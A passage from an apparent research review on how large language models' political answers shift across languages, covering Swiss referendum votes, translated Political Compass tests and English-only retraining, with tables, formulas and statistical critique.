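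| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50 | 46 | 50 | 48 | 93.8 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 45 | 52 | 51 | 46 | 83.3 |
| Grok 4.20 | 6 | 17 | 10 | 13 | 83.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 54 | 60 | 56 | 58 | 81.2 |
| Command A | 50 | 50 | 40 | 54 | 77.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 65 | 54 | 94 | 58 | 58.3 |
| Mistral Large | 17 | 19 | 38 | 82 | 50.0 |

The models would give some inconsistent answers even if the language stayed the same. They gave the same answer at all three text lengths on 81 to 96 per cent of the votes, so adding background or arguments also changed some answers. Qwen, Grok, DeepSeek and Command A gave the same answer across languages on 77 to 83 per cent of the votes, which is not far from that range, but Llama and Mistral were well below it.

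Equal percentages can also mean different things. Grok rejected nearly everything, so its answers would match across languages on about 61 per cent of the votes by chance, compared with about 12 per cent for Qwen, which voted yes about half the time. Qwen's 83.3 per cent is therefore much stronger evidence of a stable position than Grok's.

Barmettler then tested whether the changed answers in each pair of languages went mostly in one direction. The tests were statistically significant only for Llama, in all three pairs involving Italian, and for Mistral, in four of six pairs. In the other models, the changes largely cancelled out.

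Llama was more willing to approve almost any proposal in Italian, so its stance changed without a clear change in leaning. If it gave an answer on all 48 votes, it approved 45 of them. Barmettler classifies 23 of the proposals as progressive and 17 as conservative, so Llama would then have approved at least 20 of the progressive ones and 14 of the conservative ones.

The differences did not follow Swiss public opinion either. French-speaking and German-speaking cantons often vote differently on Europe, welfare and the army, a divide known as the Röstigraben. If the models had absorbed the politics of each language's speakers, their French and German answers should have differed most on the votes that divided these cantons. Barmettler found no such relationship (a correlation of -0.23, not statistically significant). With only 48 votes, the test had about a 55 per cent chance of detecting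 a true correlation of 0.3, so a weak relationship remains possible.

Memorised referendum results could explain much of GPT-5.4's consistency across languages. Its votes matched the actual result in 47 of the 48 referendums. If the results were memorised from its training data, it could give the same answer in every language whatever its political leaning, and the German title and date would make each vote easier to identify. Barmettler correctly points out that memorisation cannot explain the inconsistency of Llama and Mistral. For the six models with known release dates, agreement with the results was not significantly lower for votes held after release, but these comparisons were small, with only eight later votes each for Llama and Command A.

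### Mistral's missing answers in Romansh

Mistral voted yes on 17 per cent of the proposals in German (8 of 48) and 82 per cent in Romansh. But it refused 42 per cent of the Romansh questions, which leaves 23 yes votes out of 28 answers. Suppose that y is the share of yes votes among the answers and r is the share of questions refused. Depending on how the model would have voted on the refused questions, its full yes rate lies between

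y(1 − r) and y(1 − r) + r

For Mistral, the share of yes answers is 48 per cent if every refusal counts as a no and 90 per cent if every refusal counts as a yes. Refusals could therefore account for up to 34 points of the 65-point gap between German and Romansh, leaving at least 31.

Mistral voted yes on 23 proposals in Romansh but only eight in German, so it approved at least 15 in Romansh that it did not approve in German.

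Refusals also make Mistral look more consistent than it was. Barmettler excludes them, so a vote counts as consistent if the remaining answers agree. By this measure, Mistral was consistent on 24 of the 48 votes (50 per cent). But it answered only 28 of the votes in Romansh, and its German and Romansh answers could have matched on at most 13 of those (eight yes and five no). At least 11 of the 24 consistent votes therefore have no Romansh answer, and Mistral gave the same answer in all four languages on at most 27 per cent of the votes.

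In other cases, refusals could create the whole difference. Suppose a model would approve 24 of the 48 proposals in both German and Romansh. If, in Romansh, it refuses to answer on 20 of the 24 it would reject, its published yes rate is 24 out of 28, or 86 per cent, compared with 50 per cent in German.

Refusals can hide a difference just as easily. Suppose another model would approve 8 proposals in German and 25 in Romansh, but refuses to answer on 20 of those 25. Its published approval rate in Romansh is 5 out of the 28 proposals it answered on, or 18 per cent, almost the same as its 17 per cent in German.

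Chatbots sometimes answer more often in the smaller language. Gemini refused 98 per cent of the short German texts but 54 per cent of the Romansh ones, and its refusal rate fell to 13 per cent when it received the full text. Grok refused more often when the text was longer, especially in French. Refusals about named leaders also vary with the language. Barmettler excluded Gemini, which kept its few answers from distorting the voting results but also left one of the largest language differences in the experiment out of the consistency table.

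Researchers treat refusals differently. Kurtulus and Kruspe count a refusal as disagreement with every party. Barmettler replaces it with the neutral midpoint on Smartvote and leaves it out of the referendum comparison. The same set of answers could therefore produce three different language gaps. Readers could see how much the rule for refusals affects the results if studies published the refusal rate in each language and the lowest and highest scores the refusals allow.

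### A left-leaning questionnaire score did not predict the votes

Barmettler also compared the referendum votes with the Smartvote answers, which the models had given in German. On Smartvote, all 66 models were to the left of the average member of parliament. The eight models with usable referendum results generally agreed less with parties further to the right (average correlation -0.77).

On the referendums, that correlation was +0.34, and most models agreed most with parties in the centre. On Smartvote, they had agreed with the Social Democrats 4 points more than with the centrist party Die Mitte, but on the referendums they agreed with Die Mitte 22 points more. The models furthest left on Smartvote were not the ones that agreed most with the left on the referendums (a correlation of -0.25), though with only eight models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about -0.8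 to 0.55. The evidence for the shift towards the centre is therefore stronger than the evidence that the two tests are unrelated.

Barmettler's preferred explanation is caution. A yes vote in a Swiss referendum usually means change, and left-wing parties recommend it more often than right-wing parties do. A model that becomes more reluctant to approve change when shown a specific bill will agree less with the left, even if it has no preference between left and right. Grok fits this explanation, rejecting 91 per cent of the progressive proposals and 94 per cent of the conservative ones in German. Mistral rejected 78 and 88 per cent. But the other six models approved between 45 and 65 per cent of the proposals in German, so general reluctance does not explain their shift.

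Memory of the referendum results may explain part of this, because a model that repeated them would agree most with whichever party was most often on the winning side, which in Switzerland is usually one near the centre. Barmettler, however, argues that remembering the results would not determine which party a model agrees with. Memory is a serious alternative explanation for GPT-5.4, but not for Grok, whose votes matched the results only 60 per cent of the time.

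Other studies have found that a model's apparent leaning changes with the task. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) reports that chatbots' answers to Danish election questions placed them at the centre or on the left. When they advised fictitious voters, they disproportionately recommended the left-wing Red–Green Alliance, the centrist Moderates and the right-wing Liberal Alliance. In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash gave voting advice based on the policy preferences of 6,022 Germans. It recommended the AfD about 1.5 times as often as a standard matching formula did, and hardly ever recommended Die Linke.

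A language difference found with one kind of task may therefore not appear in another. Smartvote could help test this because it is available in German, French, Italian and English (*Beyond prompt brittleness*, 2024). Running it in Italian would show whether Llama's tendency to say yes also changes its position on the questionnaire, where agreement does not always favour the same side.

### What Romansh can suggest about Catalan

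The Romansh results show that a model can behave very differently in a small language even when the official texts have the same content. This is avoidable, since the yes rates of GPT-5.4 and Claude in Romansh were within two points of their rates in German. A researcher testing Catalan should therefore check each model separately and count its refusals.

The results don't indicate the size or direction of any change in Catalan. Romansh is an extreme case, with about 60,000 speakers and six written varieties. *ALEE* (2026) tested embedding models and found that they typically scored 10 to 20 per cent lower on Romansh than on their average language. Catalan has millions of speakers and far more written material, including the newspapers that España-Bonet collected.

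Models sometimes understand smaller languages well. In *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages* (2026), three popular models did better in several Romance languages than in English, including some with less training data. A model can also understand a language better than it writes it. *SwiLTra-Bench* (2025) found that two strong models translated Swiss legal texts well from Romansh, but that every model did worse when translating into it. Mistral had to write only one word in Romansh, so weak writing alone is unlikely to explain its votes. It may explain some answers that Barmettler's program could not read and counted as refusals.

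The size of the language cannot be the whole explanation, because Llama's yes rate in Romansh was between its French and German rates, and its largest change came in Italian, which has tens of millions of speakers.

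## Is it the language or the questionnaire? Tests of translation, wording and instrument

A questionnaire's statements rarely mean exactly the same thing in two languages, so a model that scores further left in Spanish may be responding to the language or to slightly different statements. To separate the two, Levy Yeyati and colleagues tested five models on the official versions of the Political Compass, then on new translations, reworded statements and a different questionnaire.

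The models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5, and Mistral Large from the French company Mistral. Each answered all 62 statements four times in each of three languages: English, Spanish and French. The researchers sent every statement separately, so earlier answers could not influence later ones, and asked for a single number from 0 to 3. Of the 3,720 planned answers, 3,711 were usable, so refusals had almost no effect on the results.

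### From answers to a gap between languages

The Political Compass does not publish its scoring rule. Levy Yeyati and colleagues took the weights and constants for the two formulas given earlier from a study of ChatGPT by Motoki and colleagues.

*Navigating the digital spectrum* found the same division into 18 economic and 43 social statements by submitting 372 random answer sheets to the website and inferring the scoring rules from the results. In its reconstruction, switching from one extreme answer to the other moves the score by an average of 1.11 points on an economic statement and 0.47 on a social one. Switching the answers to two economic statements can therefore move a model's score by more than two points.

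To compare Spanish with English, Levy Yeyati and colleagues subtracted the weights statement by statement, using only statements that the model had answered in both languages. If w is the weight of an answer, averaged over the four runs, then

gap = (1/c) Σ (w in Spanish − w in English)

Here c is the divisor from the scoring formula, 8 for the economic axis and 19.5 for the social one. A positive gap means the model scored further right on the economic axis, or more authoritarian on the social one, in Spanish.

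They then checked whether each gap depended on a few statements. For the economic axis, they drew at random 18 times from the 18 statements, so that some could appear more than once and others not at all, and recalculated the gap. They did this 10,000 times. A gap counts as robust here if the middle 90 per cent of the results lie on one side of zero.

This test does not measure chance variation in the model's answers, which the researchers assessed separately by comparing the four runs. It also cannot detect a translation that pushes many statements in the same direction, because every redraw uses the same translations.

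### The same side, but a different order

Of the 15 combinations of model and language, all were economically left and all but GPT-3.5 in French (0.307 on the social axis) were libertarian. These are the economic scores:

| Model | English | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | -5.651 | -3.526 | -0.870 |
| GPT-4o | -5.683 | -5.745 | -6.620 |
| GPT-5.2 | -5.714 | -5.808 | -7.433 |
| Qwen-2.5 | -6.276 | -6.276 | -5.964 |
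| Mistral Large | -4.870 | -6.589 | -6.183 |

In Spanish, four of the ten pairs of models changed order relative to English on the economic axis, and four did on the social axis. In French, four pairs changed order on the economic axis and five on the social axis.

Two models swap order when their shifts differ by more than the distance between them in English. The five models were an average of 0.575 points apart on the economic axis in English, and switching to Spanish moved a model by an average of 0.800 points. Reversals were therefore likely, even though the shifts were only about a tenth of the range of scores in the study.

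The four economic reversals in French can be read from the scores above. Each figure below is the first model's score minus the second's.

| Pair | English | French |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and Mistral Large | -0.781 | 5.313 |
| GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5 | 0.593 | -0.656 |
| GPT-5.2 and Qwen-2.5 | 0.562 | -1.469 |
| Qwen-2.5 and Mistral Large | -1.406 | 0.219 |

The study also gives the variance of each score across the four runs, which makes it possible to estimate how much of each difference could be chance. If s² is the variance of a model's score, the standard error of the difference between models a and b is

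√((s²ₐ + s²ᵦ) ÷ 4)

For Qwen and Mistral in French, this is 0.22, about the same as the difference, so the two are effectively tied. The English differences between Qwen and the two newer OpenAI models are about 1.5 standard errors or less. Of the four reversals, only the one between GPT-3.5 and Mistral is clear in both languages. The three OpenAI models were almost level in English, but they kept the same order in French.

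The evidence is stronger for the four Spanish economic reversals, which all come from Mistral's move to the left. Every difference is more than two standard errors in both languages, so the reversals are unlikely to be due to chance.

### New translations of the same statements

To test the official translations, Levy Yeyati and colleagues used DeepL, a machine translation program, to retranslate the English statements into Spanish and French. In Spanish, 55 of the 62 statements differed from the official version.

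With the official questionnaires, 13 of the 30 comparisons (five models, two axes and three language pairs) showed robust gaps. Twelve of those gaps kept their direction and remained robust with the new translations. Mistral's economic gap between Spanish and English shrank from -1.719 to -1.188 and was no longer robust.

Six other gaps became robust only with the new translations. Two of them were in Qwen's scores, which had shown no robust gap on the official questionnaires. Qwen's economic gap between Spanish and French went from -0.312 to 1.062. An auditor who used only the official versions could have concluded that Qwen's score barely depends on the language.

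The new French translation also reversed the English order of four pairs of models on economic scores, including three that the earlier translation had reversed. Qwen and Mistral returned to their English order, while GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, which were 0.031 points apart in English, changed places. These orderings come from adding the published gaps to the English scores.

Levy Yeyati and colleagues report correlations of 0.94 or higher between the gaps from the official and new translations. On the economic axis, the correlations depend partly on GPT-3.5, whose gaps were much larger than those of the other models. Without GPT-3.5, the correlation falls to about 0.79 for Spanish and English and 0.85 for French and English, with only four models left in each calculation.

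Before looking at any answers, the researchers also checked the official Spanish statements for changes in meaning and flagged ten. Removing them did not reverse any robust gap between Spanish and English. The official translations are therefore not the main cause of the differences. The English original could still contribute, because the retranslated questionnaires were compared with the same English scores.

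### How translation can change a political statement

Machine translation sometimes reverses the meaning of a sentence. *XNLIeu* (2024), a study of translation into Basque, gives the example "No, I live off campus", which a program turned into a Basque sentence meaning "I don't live off campus". If a Compass statement were reversed in this way, a model with an unchanged position would have to give the opposite answer, which would be scored as a change of opinion.

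Errors do the most damage when they mostly run in one direction. Shafiabadi and Yvon (2026), in *Biases in Translation*, adapted two statistical tests to detect this, including McNemar's test. Let b be the number of texts that change from favourable to unfavourable in translation, and c the number that change the other way. The test statistic is

(b − c)² ÷ (b + c)

Suppose a translation program changes the stance of 40 texts. If 20 change in each direction, the statistic is 0. If 30 change one way and 10 the other, it is 10, well above the usual threshold of 3.84. Both cases have the same number of errors, but only the uneven errors shift the average. Shafiabadi and Yvon tested twelve multilingual models as translators, and none reliably preserved stance in every language direction tested.

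Such shifts do not always appear. Hartung, Herygers and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Sentiment Bias in Machine Translation*, compared three older translation models in five languages and found no consistent shift in sentiment. But a translation can keep a sentence's sentiment while changing the position it supports. Newer systems are not necessarily more reliable. *Semantic Label Drift in Cross-Cultural Translation* (2026) found that large language models' cultural knowledge can make a text's label more likely to change in translation, especially on culturally sensitive subjects.

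Translation quality can also differ by the speaker's party. Lerner and Yvon (2025), in *Assessing the Political Fairness of Multilingual LLMs*, had five models translate 23,386 sentences from European Parliament debates in all 420 directions between the 21 languages in their dataset. For each direction, they ranked eight political groups from 0 (worst) to 7 (best) by how well their sentences were translated. If a model treated the groups equally, each would average about 3.5.

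By COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality, the centre-right European People's Party averaged between 5.8 and 6.7 points, depending on the model, and the centre-left Socialists and Democrats between 5.2 and 5.8. The radical left group averaged less than 1, and members without a group also did poorly. The models therefore favoured the large mainstream groups over outsiders, rather than the left over the right.

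The differences behind these rankings can be small. When one of the models translated into English, word overlap with the official text averaged 41.6 out of 100 for the Socialists and Democrats and 39.8 for the radical left. Part of that gap may come from the subjects each group talks about, although Lerner and Yvon found that party and topic each had a separate effect.

Their later study suggests a reason for the pattern. Lerner and Yvon (2026), in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, measured perplexity, which is high when a model finds a text improbable. If P is the probability that the model gives to a text of L tokens (words or word fragments), then

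perplexity = 2^(−(1/L) log₂ P)

The groups whose speeches had higher perplexity also tended to get worse translations. A model that assigns low probability to a party's wording is less likely to produce that wording when translating.

Poor translation of a radical party's speeches means that the accuracy of a translated political questionnaire could also vary with the politics of each statement, but it does not show that a Compass statement would move left or right. Lerner and Yvon raise this problem for the multi-country study by Helwe and colleagues. Lerner and Yvon, like Levy Yeyati and colleagues, describe that study's statements as machine translations, although other accounts call them human translations.

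In *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) linked translation errors to lower accuracy on translated tests, even after controlling for whether the model had answered the English question correctly.

### Rewording the statements

Translating the statements into German and back changed the wording of 53 of the English statements, 57 of the Spanish and 59 of the French, while leaving each set in its original language. The table shows how far the economic results in the other languages differed from those in English for all three kinds of questionnaire.

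| Model | Spanish, official | Spanish, new translation | Spanish, reworded | French, official | French, new translation | French, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2.125 | 2.656 | -0.031 | 4.781 | 5.625 | 2.594 |
| GPT-4o | -0.062 | -0.625 | -1.906 | -0.938 | -1.917 | -2.031 |
| GPT-5.2 | -0.094 | 0.250 | -1.031 | -1.719 | -1.625 | -3.062 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.000 | 0.594 | -1.469 | 0.312 | -0.469 | -0.500 |
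| Mistral Large | -1.719 | -1.188 | -1.562 | -1.312 | -1.750 | -1.531 |

The French results are fairly consistent. In all three versions, GPT-3.5 was further right in French than in English, while GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 and Mistral were further left. In Spanish, only GPT-4o and Mistral shifted in the same direction in all three versions.

The English wording is more likely than the Spanish wording to explain why GPT-3.5's Spanish gap disappeared. The model's economic gap between Spanish and French hardly changed, from -2.656 to -2.625. If rewording had mainly altered the Spanish answers, this gap should have changed too, unless the French answers moved by the same amount.

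The other models' results fit this explanation. On average, rewording changed the economic gap between Spanish and French by 0.44 points, compared with 1.31 for Spanish and English and 1.13 for French and English. Levy Yeyati and colleagues also report that rewording moved four models' English economic scores to the right by 0.906 to 2.469 points. They collected the two sets of answers in separate sessions, so wording may not explain all of the shift. Still, even the smallest shift was larger than the average gap between Spanish and English on the official questionnaire.

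Five statements accounted for 57 per cent of the total economic movement between Spanish and English. Lerner and Yvon describe a similar result from a survey study by Labat, Ollion and Yvon, in which models answered some questions the same way in every language but answered others differently depending on the language.

The social axis shows a more regular pattern, which Levy Yeyati and colleagues do not discuss. GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Qwen and Mistral all scored as more libertarian in Spanish and French than in English, with all three versions of the questionnaire. Some of these 24 gaps were as small as 0.2 points, and many were measured against the same English scores. Because all four models differed in the same direction, the cause could be something in the English questionnaire or a real difference in how the models respond to English.

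### What earlier tests of wording found

Researchers had already shown that small changes in wording can shift Compass scores within English. In 2024, *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* gave ten models the statements and the four possible answers without requiring them to choose one. Five of the models gave at most one valid answer. Even the model that chose most often failed to choose on about a quarter of the statements.

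The researchers then forced a choice and tried ten versions of the opening question on two models. GPT-3.5 scored -1.5 on the economic axis and -1.9 on the social one when asked how it "perceives" each statement, but -3.2 and -4.4 when told to "state" its opinion. Across the ten versions, its answers contradicted each other on 23 of the 62 statements.

Levy Yeyati and colleagues, also testing in English, scored GPT-3.5 at -5.651 on the economic axis. The two studies used different instructions and may have used different versions of the model. But the difference between -1.5 and -5.651 is almost as large as the largest gap between languages that Levy Yeyati and colleagues found.

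GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 statements when choosing from the four options, but mostly disagreed with them when answering in free text. No statement changed from disagreement to agreement. About two-thirds of the changes on the economic axis were to the right. The researchers concluded that claims about a model's opinions should be limited to the setting tested.

Later work supports the finding about wording but gives a less pessimistic view of the Compass. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) tested a small Llama model and found that prompt wording had a significant effect in three of four comparisons. The settings that control how the model picks its words had a significant effect in only one of twelve comparisons, about what chance would produce.

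*Navigating the digital spectrum* averaged each model's scores across 300 set-ups. Most of the eight models still leaned left and libertarian on average, but asking a model to reason in free text before choosing an answer also moved its score. Averaging gives a steadier estimate than any single prompt, but it cannot remove an error present in every version of a statement.

### A different questionnaire

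Levy Yeyati and colleagues repeated the comparison with the Political Coordinates Test from the website IDRlabs. GPT-5.2, Qwen and Mistral scored further left in Spanish than in English, and these gaps were robust. GPT-3.5 did not score further right in Spanish.

The researchers conclude that language differences persist across questionnaires but vary in size and direction. That is true of the official Compass, on which only Mistral showed a robust leftward gap in Spanish. The reworded Compass agrees much better with IDRlabs. On both, GPT-5.2, Qwen and Mistral moved left in Spanish, while GPT-3.5 hardly moved. The official English wording may therefore explain why the official Compass gave different results, though with so few models the agreement between the other two could be a coincidence.

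However, IDRlabs is not a strong check on the Compass. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* points out that the website lists its political test alongside one that matches people to Greek gods. When two questionnaires disagree, no independent standard shows which is closer to the truth. Barmettler found a larger disagreement between a Swiss questionnaire and referendum votes.

Qwen had no robust language gap on the official Compass, but when the researchers told it to answer as a supporter of various Argentine political movements, robust gaps appeared under four of the five identities.

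### Is the leaning a property of the model?

Levy Yeyati and colleagues argue that a score describes a particular combination of model, language and questionnaire, rather than a political trait that the model keeps across languages. The main objection is that most models stay on the same side of the political spectrum however researchers test them.

Good evidence supports that objection. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) cites work by Rozado in which models leaned in the same direction across different political tests. *PoliticsBench* (2026) used role-play over several turns instead of a questionnaire, and seven of its eight models were significantly left-leaning. The eighth, Grok, had an average score slightly to the right of zero, but the difference was not significant.

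Lerner and Yvon's perplexity study does not depend on translated questions because it used party manifestos in their original languages. Across ten languages, models generally assigned the lowest probability to the texts of nationalist parties and some of the highest to those of social democratic parties. Lerner and Yvon take this consistency as a sign that a model shares political features across languages. But common wording can also make a text more probable, so a high probability does not show that the model agrees with it.

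Checking whether a model stays on the same side of the centre is also a weak test of whether language matters. Four of the five models in the study by Levy Yeyati and colleagues scored below -5.6 on the economic axis in English, so a shift of two or three points could not take them across the centre. The same shift could move a model at -1 or -2 to the other side. Most models may stay on the same side simply because they start far from the centre.

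Barmettler also cites a study by Sakhawat and colleagues in support of stability. Differences between models explained over 90 per cent of the variation in the study's scores and phrasing less than 2 per cent, which suggests that comparisons between models are reliable. But these percentages depend on which models researchers include. A change of wording that explains little of the variation among models ranging from far left to centre can reorder the whole list when the models are as close together as these five.

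The evidence therefore supports calling GPT-5.2 economically left on the Compass in all three languages, but not calling it less left-wing than Qwen in general. In French, GPT-5.2 scores to the left of Qwen with both the official and the new translation.

The researchers' data do not establish the strongest version of their argument, that no leaning exists apart from the questionnaire. Some of the dependence on wording may be measurement error that better designs could reduce. Huang and colleagues asked each moral question with opposite terms, such as "wrong" and "right", and averaged the two results. This separates a model's judgment from its preference for saying no, which varied across combinations of model and language. A political study could likewise average the results for each statement and its opposite, using several independent translations of both. Any remaining gap between languages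 would be much harder to attribute to the questionnaire.

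## Retraining a model in English and testing it in other languages

To test whether a model's answers in different languages come from one shared political leaning, Weeber and colleagues retrained two models on English text alone, then questioned them in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. A better questionnaire could not have settled this, because it could show only that a model scores the same in, say, English and German.

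### Fifteen models before retraining

The researchers first tested 15 models as their developers had released them. They used 239 statements from European voting advice applications, each available in all five languages, in the original or in translation. Every statement had six versions: the original, three paraphrases, a negation and an opposite. The researchers paired each version with 12 versions of the instruction and sampled 30 answers per pairing, which gave 516,240 answers per model and language.

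A model with a stable opinion should give the same answer when a question is paraphrased or its answer options are reordered, and the opposite answer when the question is negated. Weeber and colleagues applied six checks of this kind and kept the models that passed at least half of them on average. The six models that qualified were Phi-3.5, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, Aya 23, Mixtral, Command R and GPT-3.5.

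The overall score runs from -1 (left) to 1 (right) and covers eight policy issues. If f is the number of answers in favour of an issue, a the number against and n the total, then

score = (1/8) Σ ℓ·(f − a)/n

Here ℓ is -1 when support is left-wing, as with expanding the welfare state, and 1 when it is right-wing, as with law and order.

The overall score in each of the other four languages did not differ significantly from the score in English. But answers in German, Spanish and Italian were significantly more favourable to environmental protection than answers in English. The differences did not match public opinion in surveys, and significant differences were much more common between models than between languages.

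The overall result may apply to fewer models than it appears to. The regression used English as the reference language and Mixtral as the reference model, and let the effect of language vary between models. With the usual coding, the figure for German is the gap between German and English for Mixtral alone, not the average across all six models. Weeber and colleagues interpret it as a general effect, though they also mention significant language effects within some of the other models.

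They also tested each model separately and found significant language differences only in Command R, Aya 23 and GPT-3.5, on environmental protection and social welfare. But the test they used, Kruskal–Wallis, can easily miss small shifts. It ranks all the scores together and checks whether scores in one language tend to rank higher, ignoring which statements are translations of each other. Suppose a model's scores on the 32 environmental statements range from -1 to 1, and each is 0.1 further left in German. Comparing each statement with its own translation would reveal the shift, because all 32 scores move the same way. The pooled ranking would miss it, because the differences between statements are much larger.

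*Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* used the same test and found significant language differences in every model. It compared scores from 11 wordings of the instruction, and these scores vary much less than scores for different political statements. The two studies may therefore disagree because they ranked different kinds of scores, rather than because their models behaved differently.

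### How the retraining worked

Weeber and colleagues retrained Phi-3.5, which has about 3 billion parameters, and the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. They used direct preference optimization, a form of finetuning in which each example contains a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one. Training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, using a frozen copy of the original model as the baseline.

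Let p₊ and p₋ be the probabilities that the model in training gives to the preferred and rejected answers, and q₊ and q₋ the probabilities that the frozen copy gives them. The quantity that training reduces is

loss = −log σ(β·[log(p₊/q₊) − log(p₋/q₋)])

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) and β sets how strongly the method holds the model close to the original. Suppose that β is 1 and the original model gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.6. At the start the two models are identical, so the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. If training changes the probabilities to 0.7 and 0.3, the loss falls to 0.25.

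The training statements came from English-language party manifestos in seven countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom and South Africa. The researchers sampled 5,000 left-wing and 5,000 right-wing sentences. They turned each sentence into two questions asking whether the model agreed with it, with the answer options in opposite orders, which produced 20,000 examples. To move a model left, they marked agreement with left-wing sentences and disagreement with right-wing ones as preferred. To move it right, they reversed the preferences. Agreement was the preferred answer in half of the examples, so a model could not succeed by learning to agree with everything.

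The retraining moved the models in the intended direction on most issues in all five languages. Training to the right moved them further than training to the left, probably because they started on the left. Afterwards, Phi-3.5 showed no significant differences between languages, and Llama 3.1 showed one, on social welfare, after the training to the right.

The models also gave fewer usable answers after retraining, especially outside English.

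| Prompt language | Usable answers before, % | Usable answers after, % |
|---|---|---|
| English | 99.4 | 96.3 |
| German | 95.5 | 89.7 |
| Spanish | 97.8 | 87.0 |
| French | 98.1 | 86.5 |
| Italian | 97.8 | 90.7 |

The first column covers all six models and the second covers only the retrained ones, so some of the drop may come from the change of models. Weeber and colleagues suggest that the retrained models sometimes replied in English to questions in other languages. If the French score was near zero, the missing answers could have shifted it by up to 0.135 in either direction. A shift that large would require nearly all the missing answers to lean the same way, but it would be enough to hide a modest difference between French and English.

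The researchers also had the models write short opinion pieces on pairs of alternatives such as privatisation and public ownership. Models trained to the left wrote the most left-wing texts and models trained to the right wrote the least left-wing ones, but almost all of the models still leaned left in their writing. The training therefore affected the models' writing as well as their choice between "agree" and "disagree". The published prompts for this task are in English, so the results do not show whether the change in writing carried over to other languages.

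### What moving together can and cannot show

English training should have had little effect on answers in the other languages if the model had a separate leaning in each, but should have changed answers in all five languages if it had one shared leaning. The first stage could not distinguish these possibilities, because both allow equal scores before retraining. The second stage can, and its result is good evidence that the five languages share something that affects political answers.

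But a model can have a leaning that is shared across languages and still differ between them. Suppose its score in each language is c + d, where c is the same in every language and d is specific to that language. If English training adds t to c, the score in every language shifts by t, and the gaps between languages stay the same.

Such a gap could be large. Levy Yeyati and colleagues found a difference of nearly five points between GPT-3.5's economic scores in French and English on the official Political Compass. If retraining moved both scores three points to the right, the shift would be uniform, but the gap would stay the same. Retraining therefore cannot rule out differences left over from pretraining. The evidence that such differences are small in Weeber and colleagues' models comes from the first stage, which used less sensitive tests.

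The significance test compared scores in the five languages after retraining, not how far each score had moved, so it is also uncertain how uniform the movement was. If the French score had moved only 80 per cent as far as the English one, the test could easily have missed the difference.

The effects of finetuning may also spread unusually widely. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, trained GPT-4.1 on left-leaning or right-leaning questions and answers about economics. Its answers also shifted on criminal justice, the environment and cultural taste. Putting the same examples in a prompt shifted its answers in the same direction, but finetuning shifted them further. The study looked at topics rather than languages, but it suggests that a model can generalise a political leaning well beyond its training examples. This does not prove that the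 model's opinions formed a single unit before finetuning.

Weeber and colleagues' finetuning method may have helped the political shift spread to other languages. They left the model's original parameters fixed and trained only small added components, called LoRA adapters, which are active whatever the prompt language. Adapters this small may learn one broad political shift more easily than a separate adjustment for each language. Retraining all the parameters would show whether the choice of method matters.

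The experiment covered only two small models, one training language and five European languages with plenty of text online. Weeber and colleagues cite a study by Choenni and colleagues in which finetuning changed cultural values by different amounts across 12 Western and non-Western languages. They still expect that a model would be unlikely to behave differently in a language with less training data than it does in English. Barmettler's Swiss referendum results give reason to doubt this, because Mistral approved far more proposals in Romansh than in German. Mistral may have been more inclined to say yes in Romansh without its political leaning changing, but the result shows that a model does not always behave the same way in a language with little data as in one with more.

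### Did the screening remove the exceptions?

Nine of the 15 models failed the stability checks, including all four bilingual models, each built for English and one of German, Spanish, French or Italian. A fifth model from the same family, Occiglot, which covers all five languages, also failed. The bilingual models were plausible candidates for having a distinct leaning in German or Spanish.

The checks measured how stable a model's answers were within each language, so a model that was consistently left-wing in English and consistently right-wing in German could have passed. But the models that passed may have been tuned more thoroughly, and that tuning might also have made their answers more alike across languages. The result therefore applies to models with stable answers, not to multilingual models in general.

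*Polyglots or Multitudes?* (Labat, Ollion and Yvon, 2026) used a stricter filter and still found differences between languages. It put questions from the European Values Study to more than 30 models in eight languages, using only human translations. Varying the order of the answers, the labels of the options and the last character of the prompt gave 5,760 versions of each question across the eight languages. The study kept only the models that, on average, gave their most common answer to a question more than 40 per cent of the time, twice the rate expected by chance.

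This filter penalises models whose answers depend on the language, because it pools the languages. A model that always gave one answer in four languages and a different one in the other four would reach only 50 per cent. Seven models passed, but all of them still gave language-specific answers to some questions.

The differences depended strongly on the question. Labat and colleagues grouped the answers from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 into agree, neutral and disagree, and measured their spread on a scale from 0 (unanimous) to about 1.585 (an even split). The spread was 0.11 on a question about taxes for the environment and 1.56 on whether work should come before leisure. These figures combine the effects of language and prompt format, but they show why an average over many questions can look stable even when some individual answers vary.

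### Shared representations and English as a pivot

One possible explanation for why English training changes answers in Italian is that a model represents a sentence's meaning in much the same way in any language, and that this shared representation is closest to English. Weeber and colleagues consider this plausible but did not examine their models' internal workings.

The idea that English has a special role comes largely from Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*. They studied Llama 2, whose training data was 89.7 per cent English. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which updates a list of numbers, h. After the last layer, it multiplies h by a matrix U to get a score for every word or word fragment it knows, and converts the scores into probabilities:

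p = softmax(U·h)

Wendler and colleagues applied this final step to earlier layers, a technique called the logit lens. When Llama 2 translated the French word *fleur* into Chinese, the intermediate layers gave a high probability to the English word "flower". The Chinese word overtook it only in the last layers. The researchers suggest that the middle layers work with abstract concepts whose representations lie closer to English words than to words in other languages. They do not conclude that the model translates everything into English first.

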